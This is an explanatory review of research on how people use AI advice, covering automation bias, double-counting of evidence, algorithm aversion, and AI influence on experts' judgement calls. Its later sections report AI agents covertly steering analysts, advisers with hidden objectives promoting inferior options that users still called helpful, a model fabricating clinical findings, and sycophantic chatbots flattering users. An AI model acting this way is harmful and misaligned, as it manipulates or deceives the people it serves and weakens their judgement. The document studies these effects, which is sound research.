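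People's opinions of AI may affect how well they make decisions with its advice. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people to tell real faces from synthetic ones, using guidance that was right only half the time, no better than chance. Among those who thought the guidance came from an AI, people with a favourable view of AI did worse at the task. Among those who thought it came from humans, trust in other people made no difference. The researchers didn't assign these attitudes at random, so something else about the people who viewed AI favourably could explain the result.

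### The effort of checking

Checking an AI's suggestion takes more work than accepting it, which usually takes one click. Bengio and colleagues identify this as one cause of automation bias, drawing on the experiment with 2,784 participants in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025). Participants saw tables from company reports alongside greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted, and judged whether each figure was correct. Half also had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one.

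People who faced the extra step accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the two groups were about equally accurate after Beck and colleagues adjusted for participants' characteristics. The extra effort therefore made people less willing to intervene without making their answers worse overall. The same change in behaviour could do serious harm where a missed error is much worse than a false alarm.

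Willingness to check isn't enough if the person can't recognise the error. In one study, participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors when spotting them required understanding the rules for what counts as an emission. Someone who doesn't understand these rules might have made the same mistake without AI, so some of the apparent automation bias may be lack of knowledge. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, perhaps because many were already doing their best.

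### Why a more reliable aid makes its errors harder to catch

People have less reason to check an aid that is usually right. Suppose a check takes one minute and catches half of the aid's errors. If the aid is wrong in 10% of cases, a person finds one error for every 20 minutes of checking. Finding one takes 200 minutes if the aid is wrong in 1% of cases, and more than 33 hours if it is wrong in 0.1%. A busy person who notices that checks almost never find an error will probably check less often.

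The more accurate the software is, the more likely it is to be right when a user disagrees with it. Suppose a radiologist is right 85% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and her errors are unrelated to the software's. If the software is 90% accurate, it is right in 61% of their disagreements. If it is 99% accurate, it is right in 95% of them. To catch one of its rare errors, she has to insist on her own answer even though she is usually wrong when they disagree. She needs some sign that this case is different, but she has seen few software errors from which to learn the signs.

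Experiments partly support this. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people make more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. Beck and colleagues made the first three suggestions either all right or all wrong and found no clear effect on how people treated the next seven, but three cases may be too few to change anyone's habits.

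A more reliable aid can be safer even if people catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose a less accurate aid makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases and people catch 60, so 40 reach patients. A better aid makes 10 errors in the same number of cases and people catch only one, so nine reach patients. The better aid does more harm only if its uncaught errors are, on average, more than about 4.4 times as serious, which could happen if it fails mainly on unusual and dangerous cases. A hospital could also cause harm by assuming that its staff still catch 60% of errors when they now catch 10%.

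### Do explanations help?

Showing people the reasons behind an AI's advice may not help them recognize when it is wrong, partly because many explanations are approximations that a separate method computes after the AI has given its answer. As Sánchez points out, these explanations may not match how the system reached its conclusion, and a persuasive one can raise trust without helping anyone spot errors.

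*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations on 101 American radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 cases, either without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4.

| What radiologists saw | Change in accuracy compared with no AI | GPT-4's own accuracy | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
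|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | +5.0 points (could be chance) | 75% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, ranked, with brief reasons | +2.5 points (could be chance) | 65% for the first choice | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 80% | 30% |

(The ranges depend on whether the explanation was itself correct.)

Step-by-step reasoning clearly helped, but Spitzer and colleagues' figures give little support for their conclusion that it enabled radiologists to identify and correct the AI's errors. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. Some of the gain could have come from GPT-4 being right more often when it reasoned step by step, although radiologists still did better with this format after the researchers adjusted for that. The reasoning may also have made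 radiologists more willing to accept correct diagnoses. The rates in the last column are rough because each format contained only four to seven wrong diagnoses.

The ranked list did worst, even though it resembles how doctors normally weigh alternatives. When the list's first option was wrong, radiologists followed it in most cases.

Explaining an AI's advice may discourage a person from accepting wrong advice in one way and encourage it in another. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) had 200 people classify prices with an AI's help, and showed some of them which features lay behind each recommendation. The transparency this gave people was directly associated with fewer switches from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. But it was also associated with more trust in the AI's competence and a stronger sense that the AI was responsible for the outcome,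 and people with these attitudes abandoned right answers more often. The researchers randomised the explanations but not the attitudes, so the evidence that explanations affect attitudes is stronger than the evidence that those attitudes affect decisions.

### Does it help to decide first?

Another remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, so that they have their own view to compare with the advice. This should help most with errors of omission, because a radiologist who has already searched the whole scan doesn't depend on the software to mark every tumour. Liu and colleagues describe a supervision scheme in which junior doctors state their own reasoning before they look at the AI's.

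The evidence that deciding first helps is indirect. The pathologists had estimated every image alone two weeks before they saw the AI's figures, and some still gave up correct answers, so deciding first doesn't fully protect people. They seem to have been much harder to mislead than the radiologists in the mammography experiment, who saw the suggestion along with the scan, but the task, the advice and the way of counting errors all differed. A proper test would give similar people the same cases and advice, and randomise only whether they answered first. It should also record how long they took, since reading every case unaided uses up much of the time the AI could save. People who know they will see the AI's answer might also give a careless first one.

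### Does training help?

Skitka found that teaching people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. The 44 doctors who received planted chatbot errors had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, so such a course doesn't eliminate automation bias. It may still have helped them, but the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison.

Kahn and colleagues compared a trained group with an untrained one, though they didn't assign people to these groups. They gave 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point the same task that 702 young, university-educated members of the public in nine countries had done earlier. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

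The main results come from the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right, compared with 9.0% for the public. In trials where the advice was wrong, the adjusted rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

Cadets also paid more attention to how far they should trust the advice. They changed their answer in 8.5% of cases when the source of the advice had supposedly been tested extensively, and in 4.6% when testing was still under way. The public switched at almost the same rate in both situations (11.7% and 11.4%). This difference is the experiment's best evidence that the cadets were better calibrated, because a general reluctance to change their minds would not explain it.

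The experiment is much weaker evidence that training caused the gap in automation bias. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, but they also differed from the public in other ways. In practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, sex, and knowledge of and trust in AI. But the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had come into wide use. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part, and none faced the consequences of a real strike. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, since participants always answered before any advice arrived.

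The cadets did no better than the public at accepting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of all trials and the public in 45.1%. Those figures look too high. Advice was correct in about half of the trials, so people would have had to reject almost nine in ten correct recommendations. The figures probably include many trials where the participant's first answer already agreed with the advice, so there was nothing to change.

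## Overruling good advice and miscounting evidence

People can also waste an AI's correct advice, which lowers *a* in the accuracy formula. They may reject the advice, or use it but misjudge how much it adds to what they already know. This misjudgment can make their decisions worse than if they had never seen the advice.

### Why a better AI did not help radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients at Stanford's hospital. An AI trained on about 224,000 X-rays gave a probability for each of several abnormalities. The researchers varied whether radiologists saw these probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI used only the X-ray, not the history. All the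 radiologists worked both with and without the AI, and some read the same patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings. The researchers scored the readings against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because many chest conditions have no definitive test.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its probabilities did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history did, bringing their estimates 4% closer to the specialists' verdict. The radiologists did respond to the AI, moving their estimates 18% closer to its probabilities. Offering some of them a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference, so a lack of incentive did not seem to be the problem.

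The average combined gains and losses. Radiologists did better with the AI when it gave a low probability of an abnormality, and worse when it gave an intermediate one. It helped them when they would otherwise have been unsure, but made them less accurate when they would have been confident that nothing was wrong. These losses need explaining, because someone who combines evidence correctly can't expect to do worse with more of it.

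Agarwal and colleagues explained them with a model based on odds, which compare the chance that a patient has a disease with the chance that they don't. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Evidence multiplies the odds by some factor, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI's factor) + d × log(odds from the person's own reading)

A person who gives both sources their proper weight has *b* and *d* equal to 1. In the version that fitted best, *d* was 0.87 and *b* was only 0.26. When the AI's evidence should have multiplied the odds by 6, the radiologists acted as if it had multiplied them by about 1.6.

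Giving the AI too little weight wastes good advice, but it can't by itself make the advice harmful. The person adjusts their judgment in the right direction, but not far enough. If this partial adjustment changes their decision, the full adjustment would have changed it too. (Strictly, this requires *d* to be exactly 1, and 0.87 is slightly lower.) The model could reproduce the losses only if radiologists also treated the AI's reading as independent of their own, although both relied on the same X-ray.

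### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose 10% of patients like this one have a disease. The doctor sees something on the scan that multiplies the odds of disease by 4, and the AI's reading multiplies them by 6. Her conclusion should depend on how much the two readings rely on the same evidence.

| Evidence | Odds | Chance of disease |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone reads the scan | 1 to 9 | 10% |
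| The doctor's reading alone | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Both readings, if they are independent | 24 to 9 | 73% |
| Both readings, if the AI's already contains everything the doctor saw | 6 to 9 | 40% |

In the last row, the AI's factor of 6 already includes the doctor's factor of 4, so multiplying by both counts the doctor's factor twice. Economists call this error correlation neglect. If she treats patients whose chance of disease is above 50%, she will treat this one when she shouldn't. She would not have made that mistake using only her own estimate of 31%, nor would a clinic that relied only on the AI's estimate of 40%.

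Overlap can even lead someone to change their estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the chance of disease at 50%, and the AI then gives 30%. If the AI has taken account of everything she saw, including the shadow, she should lower her estimate to 30%. But 30% is well above the 10% rate among all patients, so if she treats it as new evidence of disease, she will raise her estimate to 79%. The radiologists' estimates did rise, on average, when the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, though correct reasoning would have lowered them.

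Agarwal and colleagues sorted readings by what would happen to a radiologist's estimate if the radiologist treated the AI's evidence as independent, then checked how the real radiologists' estimates had changed.

| Effect of treating the AI's reading as independent | Share of readings | Actual change in distance from the specialists' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the estimate the right way, without overshooting | 25% | 11 points closer |
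| Moves it the right way, but may overshoot | 54% | 3 points further away |
| Moves it the wrong way | 22% | 4 points further away |

Weighted by how common they are, these gains and losses cancel almost exactly, which fits the finding of no average benefit.

The evidence for double-counting is indirect. The researchers inferred it from which model fitted best, without varying the overlap themselves, and they had not registered this part of the analysis in advance. They used a panel of radiologists as the standard of truth, so the AI would be marked wrong whenever it found an abnormality that the panel missed. The main results held under several other definitions of the right answer.

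### When two mistakes cancel out

Giving an AI too little weight can protect people from counting evidence twice. If the doctor in the example gives the AI a quarter of its proper weight, its factor of 6 shrinks to about 1.6 and she arrives at 41%. That is almost right if the AI's reading already includes everything she saw. But if the two readings are independent, the right answer is 73%, and she will leave a sick patient untreated. Persuading doctors to trust an AI more could therefore make their decisions worse, unless they also learn how much its evidence overlaps with theirs.

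Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) work this out mathematically in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. They define overlap as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. If the person ignores overlap and gives the AI full weight, a more capable AI can reduce accuracy once overlap exceeds 50%. If the person gives the AI a quarter of its proper weight, that threshold rises to 87.5%.

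The average loss of accuracy in this model can be small. Suppose a doctor is right 84% of the time alone, and an AI has only a third of her evidence. By Kong and colleagues' formula, if she treats its advice as new evidence, her accuracy falls to about 83%. But the formula assumes that disease is as likely as not and that a miss is as bad as a false alarm, so we can infer little from it about a rare disease with a dangerous treatment.

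Kong and colleagues also applied the model to 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. These people gave the AI about a quarter of its proper weight, close to the figure for radiologists, and still gained 21 percentage points. Giving it the proper weight would have added about 2.6 points with GPT-4o and almost nothing with Llama. There was too little overlap in the data to tell clearly whether people allowed for it.

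When an AI's information overlaps with a person's, the AI has less to add, even if the person reasons perfectly. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) treats this loss as separate from the harm of double-counting. Developers can reduce both problems by training an AI to supply what its users lack. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes Moehring's argument that a slightly less accurate AI could help people more if its information were independent of theirs.

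Another remedy is to divide the cases. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that, given how radiologists actually used the AI, a hospital would do best to leave some cases to the AI and others to radiologists who don't see its output. Even if missing a disease were extremely harmful, radiologists would handle only about half the cases, mostly without the AI. In an editorial announced by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025), Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the experiment, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have since argued for giving radiologists and AI separate roles.

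Nobody in the experiment worked under such a division, so its benefits are a projection. They also depend on radiologists continuing to misuse the AI. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, they would get the AI's help in many more cases under the same calculation. Radiologists in the Swedish MASAI trial found more cancers when they saw the software's marks, so the conclusion may not apply to every tool.

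### Trials of doctors with chatbots

The 2024 GPT-4 trial described earlier, which involved 50 doctors, found that using the chatbot barely improved doctors' scores, even though the chatbot did far better alone. The scores don't show whether doctors read its correct answers and rejected them, or asked questions that didn't produce those answers.

The model in that trial is now several generations old, and later trials have found clearer gains. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) cites a randomised trial that found a modest improvement when doctors used GPT-4 for patient-care tasks in which information arrived in stages. It also cites more recent studies suggesting that gains may depend on training doctors to use AI or giving them a structured way to work with it.

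The largest reduction in serious errors comes from a cardiology study. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026), nine general cardiologists assessed 107 past patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two cardiologists assessed each patient, one of them with help from AMIE, an experimental Google AI system. Specialists in these diseases then judged the assessments without knowing which had involved AI. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of assessments made with AMIE and 24.3% of those made without it. Important content was missing from 17.8% of assessments made with AMIE and 37.4% of the others.

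The cardiologists questioned some of what AMIE told them. In one case, it described an abnormality of the heart muscle that was not in the imaging report, then corrected itself when the cardiologist challenged it. The cardiologists reported that AMIE fabricated something likely to matter clinically in 6.5% of cases. But the study included only nine doctors, several of the researchers work for Google, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The comparison also didn't include AMIE alone, so it can't show how much good advice the cardiologists turned down.

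Cusacovich and colleagues had thirteen Spanish family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In about half of them, an AI assistant listened and suggested diagnoses. The correct diagnosis was among the doctors' top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. Doctors without the assistant could not look anything up, which probably made it seem more useful than it would be in a real clinic. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

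The same trial suggests how much a doctor's errors and an AI's can overlap. The software generated suggestions in every consultation, even when doctors couldn't see them. When its leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who couldn't see it still made a matching error in 39% of cases, compared with 56% for doctors who could, though that difference could be due to chance. When an AI agrees with a diagnosis a doctor has already made, the doctor should therefore be less reassured than if their errors were unrelated.

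Specialists may have less to gain from AI advice. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, gave 28 doctors five cases each. The doctors made a diagnosis, saw ten suggestions from a chatbot, and could then revise their answer. The suggestions clearly helped less experienced doctors but did not significantly help specialists in blood diseases. When the correct diagnosis was missing from the list, doctors often failed to improve and sometimes did worse. With only seven doctors at each level of experience, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit for specialists.

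### Distrust and overconfidence

Algorithm aversion means rejecting an algorithm's advice even when it is known to be more accurate than the alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey popularized the term in a 2015 paper on how people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. People who underuse an AI may simply be too sure of their own judgment, so underuse alone doesn't show algorithm aversion.

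Few of the radiologists who gave the AI so little weight distrusted it. Only 16% of those surveyed thought it inaccurate, and 13% thought it unlikely to help in practice. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) used an online fact-checking experiment and again found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, largely because they were overconfident in their own information. People also put in less effort when the AI was confident, so they could rely on it too much while searching for evidence and too little when making the final judgement.

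The West Point experiment suggests the same thing. Kahn and colleagues count every rejection of correct AI advice as algorithm aversion, but acknowledge that some people may have been confident in their first answer. Participants were no more willing to change their answer for a human analyst than for an AI. Members of the public switched in 12.1% of trials with AI advice and 11.1% with human advice, and cadets switched in 6.5% and 6.1%. If people resist human advice just as much, reassuring them about the algorithm may not help much. Showing them how often their own first answers are wrong might help more, though neither experiment tested this.

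Kahn and colleagues argue that rejecting a system's correct output can be as harmful as accepting a wrong one. Their example is the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgement instead.

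The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's recordings showed the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian identification code, while crew members reported a fighter jet descending towards them. The computer had the right data, but the crew acted on a false account of it. They may have misread or misreported the data under pressure, which would be a different failure from distrusting the machine and would call for a different remedy, such as a clearer display.

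### Following only the advice that fits

Selective use means following advice when it suits one's existing views and rejecting it when it doesn't. It can cause a tool that is equally accurate for everyone to harm some groups more than others. Suppose software flags 20 benefit claims as fraudulent, ten from a district that an official already suspects and ten from elsewhere, and half of the flags in each group are wrong. The official stops payment on all ten claims from the suspected district without checking them, but checks the other ten and clears the five honest claimants. Five honest people lose their payments, all from one district, and the official can defend each decision by citing the software's flag.

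People's willingness to correct an AI can also depend on the kind of mistake it makes. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a mark of 5 out of 10. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had. The mark was always wrong, because the work deserved 8 in some cases and 2 in the others. A list showed which answers were correct, so teachers could easily work out the fair mark.

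| Mark given | Average error in the teacher's own mark, if a colleague gave the first mark | Average error, if an AI gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

Teachers corrected a harsh mark less when they thought it came from an AI than when they thought it came from a colleague. After adjusting for differences between teachers, Goulas et al. put the effect at 0.3 points, or 22% of the error under the colleague label. For lenient marks, the label made no clear difference. The teachers deferred more to wrong advice when it was labelled as AI, the reverse of algorithm aversion, even though on average they were reluctant to let AI grade their students. This suggests that people's stated attitudes to AI are a poor guide to whether they will overrule it.

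The experiment doesn't show that teachers favoured advice that suited them, because the effect did not vary significantly with how strictly they normally marked. Goulas and colleagues think a harsh AI seemed more competent to teachers. Their evidence is weak, since they asked about competence only after teachers had chosen a mark. They also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than the human colleague in both situations.

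Judges' overrides of pretrial risk scores let researchers study how people use algorithmic advice when the consequences are real. A judge can detain a defendant even if the score indicates that release is safe. Comparing outcomes only among released defendants would leave out everyone the judges detained, a gap called the selective labels problem.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022), a study of American bail decisions, found that about 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those judges made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm and seemed to make more use of relevant information that it lacked. A ban on overrides would therefore have made most judges' decisions more accurate, but it would also have prevented the good overrides.

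An override can also reflect a disagreement about aims. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), Stevenson and Doleac studied risk scores that Virginia introduced for sentencing. The scores influenced sentences, but the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were often lenient with young defendants, whom the scores rated as high risk largely because of their age. That leniency is a mistake if the only aim is to reduce reoffending, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less to blame. A more accurate prediction of reoffending would not change that.

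## Adopting the AI's framing when there is no single right answer

Many high-stakes decisions involve choices that no data can settle, such as how much a defendant's youth should count at sentencing. A man with slow-growing prostate cancer may have to choose between surgery, which could leave him incontinent, and regular monitoring, during which the cancer could spread.

A judgement call is a choice between options that are equally defensible on the evidence. *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (Anthropic, 2026) notes that such choices often depend on the experience and values of the person making them. The accuracy formula does not apply here, because it depends on how often people follow right and wrong advice, and neither option is wrong. Researchers can still measure influence by randomising which option the AI favours and checking whether people's choices change. This shows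 how much the AI affected a decision, but not whether it made the decision worse.

### Fifty analysts and a hidden coin flip

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026), in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, ran an experiment of this kind for Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Fifty professional analysts spent about an hour working with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code, to judge whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or discontinue an advisory service for its members. The board wanted productivity to rise by about 3% to 4% but had not defined productivity, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial.

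Before making a recommendation, each analyst had to make four choices about methods. For each choice, and for the recommendation itself, the researchers used a virtual coin flip to choose which of two options the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to raise its assigned option and make the best honest case for it. The agent was not allowed to invent data or hide unfavourable results, and it could change its position if the data clearly refuted it. The analysts did not know about the coin flips.

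| Choice | The two options | Analysts who took the agent's side |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | Equally, or by how much they produce | 90% |
| How to compare farms | By how much they changed after joining, or by their level of productivity after statistical adjustment | 82% |
| Which farms to assess | Those that joined the service, or all members | 81% |

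Each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points. If the advice raises yield per hectare by 5% and costs per hectare by 4%, yield per unit of cost rises by only about 1%. Both measures of yield are correct, but the first supports expanding the service and the second supports ending it.

On average, analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. They would have matched it half the time by chance, so the researchers also compared how often analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it and when it favoured the alternative. The difference was 72 percentage points (95% interval 60 to 83). If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, the coin flip determined about 72% of the choices. The other 28% would have been the same either way, and half of them matched the agent's option by chance, bringing the total to 86%.

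In 38 cases, an analyst had already expressed a preference before the agent gave its own. Analysts then changed their minds 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% of the time when it agreed. One analyst had spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan. When the agent argued for changing two of the plan's choices, the analyst accepted in a short reply. Neither research experience nor trust in AI reliably changed how much the agent influenced people, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese news report.

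The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured expanding the service, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured ending the service. The estimated effect was 17 percentage points (p = 0.069), so a gap at least that large would appear about 7% of the time even if the agent's preference made no difference. By that stage there was little left to argue about, because the estimate either met the board's threshold or didn't.

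But the agent had already influenced that estimate. The researchers could correctly predict 82% of the recommendations to expand or discontinue from only the options the agent had favoured in the four earlier choices, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common recommendation. They had not planned this analysis in advance, but it suggests that someone who reviewed only the final step would have missed most of the agent's influence.

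### What the analysts said about their choices

Afterwards, the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices without looking back at the conversation. Of the 50 analysts, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Average confidence was 71 out of 100 among analysts who had sided with the agent on all four choices and 73 among the others.

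Repeating an argument doesn't prove that someone adopted it without thinking. Someone persuaded by a good argument will naturally give it when asked for a reason, and most people explaining a choice don't say who suggested it. The analysts also remembered most of their decisions accurately. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or simply went along.

Either way, their explanations were a poor guide to the AI agent's influence. This also happens without AI. In an experiment described in The Transmitter, estate agents were given property listings with manipulated prices. They anchored on those prices as heavily as students did, but while the students admitted it, the professionals largely denied it and credited their own judgement. The data scientist Stephen Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, concludes that asking people how much they relied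 on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. A hospital or court that uses such statements to check its staff's independence could be misled.

### How far the trial applies

The trial's agent was instructed to argue for one side, unlike an ordinary agent. No group used an agent without these instructions, so the trial can't show how often people follow an agent's usual preferences. Those preferences can be very strong. In a separate check, an agent with no assigned side made the same five choices in 91% of runs, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial. Each choice had two options, so 32 combinations were possible. But an agent that quietly picks an option may persuade people less than one that argues for it, or more, if nobody notices that it made a choice.

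The trial used one model and one task with artificial data. The analysts knew the statistical methods but not farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. In 77% of decisions, the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position, and many analysts probably had no opinion at that point. A cancer specialist choosing between treatments she has used for 20 years would have more knowledge to weigh against the agent's argument.

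The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun, which weakens the usual protection against choosing an analysis to fit the results. This could hardly explain a 72-point effect, but it gives more reason to doubt the 17-point effect on the recommendation, which was already borderline.

### Did quality fall, or only independence?

For each of the four choices, the researchers had picked two defensible options, so following the agent could not in itself make an analysis wrong. Analysts who used the agent did much better on checkable errors than the eleven who chose to work without it. Reviewers graded all the work without knowing who had used AI.

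| | With the agent (50 analysts) | Without it (11 analysts) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors in method or code | 3 (6%) | 6 (55%) |
| Median time | 65 minutes | 90 minutes |

Chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap in errors, even with only 11 people in one group. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to work with or without the agent. People who declined it may have been less skilled, less careful, or different in some other way that affected their work. The comparison suggests that the agent prevented errors, but it is only weak evidence of how many.

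*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) found that among 20 professionals who used the same AI agent for a data-science hiring test, those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, and therefore finished less of it. Everyone in this study had the agent, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that users made fewer errors than non-users. It suggests that people lose some of the benefit if they hand over too much, though weaker professionals may have chosen to delegate more.

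The analysts in the coin-flip trial clearly lost independence, but there is no sign that their work got worse. An analyst working alone would also have had to pick a measure of productivity, and the board's answer would have depended on which analyst it happened to hire. So for the board, an arbitrary choice by the agent isn't obviously worse than one by an analyst.

Adopting the AI's framing would matter more if the person had relevant knowledge that the AI lacked. The analysts had little such knowledge, because they knew little about farming. But a doctor may know that her patient cares for a disabled wife and dreads a long recovery from surgery. If an AI's good general case for surgery persuades her, she may recommend an option that is defensible for most patients but wrong for him.

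An AI could also steer people toward worse choices if someone gave it a bad preference. In an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, 233 people rated options for financial or emotional decisions before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden objective to promote an inferior option, such as a product that didn't exist or one that locked the buyer into a subscription. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that these advisers raised the odds of preferring the inferior option roughly five- to eightfold. More than three-quarters of the people who consulted these advisers still called them helpful.

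Those advisers were free to mislead people, whereas the analysts' agent had to be honest. A trained analyst might also catch a bad option that a shopper would miss. Still, the experiment gives little reason to expect people to reliably notice if an AI went from choosing between equally good options to promoting worse ones.

### Ranking, filtering and defaults

Software can settle a judgement call by the order in which it lists the options, without giving any reasons. Suppose a benefits office has 500 suspicious claims and time to investigate 50. One claim has a 40% chance of being fraudulent and would cost £500 if it were. Another has a 10% chance and would cost £4,000. Sorting by the chance of fraud puts the first claim higher, but sorting by expected loss puts the second higher, because 10% of £4,000 is £400 and 40% of £500 is only £200.

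Either order of cases is defensible, but each sends investigators to different people. If the software's developers chose the order, the officials may never learn that they had a choice. Each investigation can be careful and correct, so an audit of the completed cases would find nothing wrong.

A filter goes further than a ranking because it removes options from view. TinyFish, an AI agent company, describes how this could work in shopping. If agents make millions of purchases a day, the criteria they use to filter products start to work like a standard that nobody published or voted on. Products that don't meet the criteria stop appearing. The same could happen to treatments if an AI gave doctors a shortlist, since a doctor can weigh the three options on her screen without thinking of a fourth.

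A default is the option that takes effect if the person changes nothing, such as a dose that software has already entered on a prescription form. People keep defaults partly because changing them takes effort, as in Beck and colleagues' experiment. A ranked list can have a similar effect by steering people towards its first entry, as it did with Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists. Both experiments had right answers, so people had a reason to resist these influences. In a judgement call, the first or easiest option is also a good one, so people have less reason to look further.

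### How a risk score can change a person's aims

A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial has to estimate the risk that the defendant will flee or commit a crime, and then decide how much risk justifies jailing someone who has not been convicted. A risk score is supposed to help only with the estimate.

Suppose a judge detains people she considers more than 30% likely to offend. After a year of seeing a risk score at the top of every file, she detains people above 20%. Her estimates may have become more accurate, but she now jails defendants with a 25% risk because she gives risk more weight than she used to. Nobody decided to change the policy, and a study of her predictions would show only the improvement in accuracy.

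In *Algorithmic risk assessments can alter human decision-making processes in high-stakes government contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) had members of the public make simulated decisions about releasing defendants before trial and granting government loans. Seeing a risk score changed how participants estimated risk and how heavily they weighed it against other aims. A more accurate score would not prevent the change in weighing, because that change lies in how people use the estimate.

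The participants were not officials, and their decisions did not affect real defendants or borrowers. Professionals with firm views about their aims may be harder to influence. The Virginia judges' leniency towards young defendants is some evidence that a score doesn't always displace other aims, though the judges could still have changed how much weight they gave to risk overall.

### When a chatbot agrees with the user

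Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, can also distort a judgement call by strengthening the user's first view instead of replacing it. A manager inclined to dismiss an employee after a complaint might give a chatbot a one-sided account of the case, receive a well-argued endorsement and become more certain without learning anything new about the case.

The best evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), which reports two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, 804 people read about a hypothetical dispute and then saw an AI response that either affirmed their side's actions or matched most people's judgment of those actions. In the other, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic AI over eight rounds. Sycophantic responses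 left people more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

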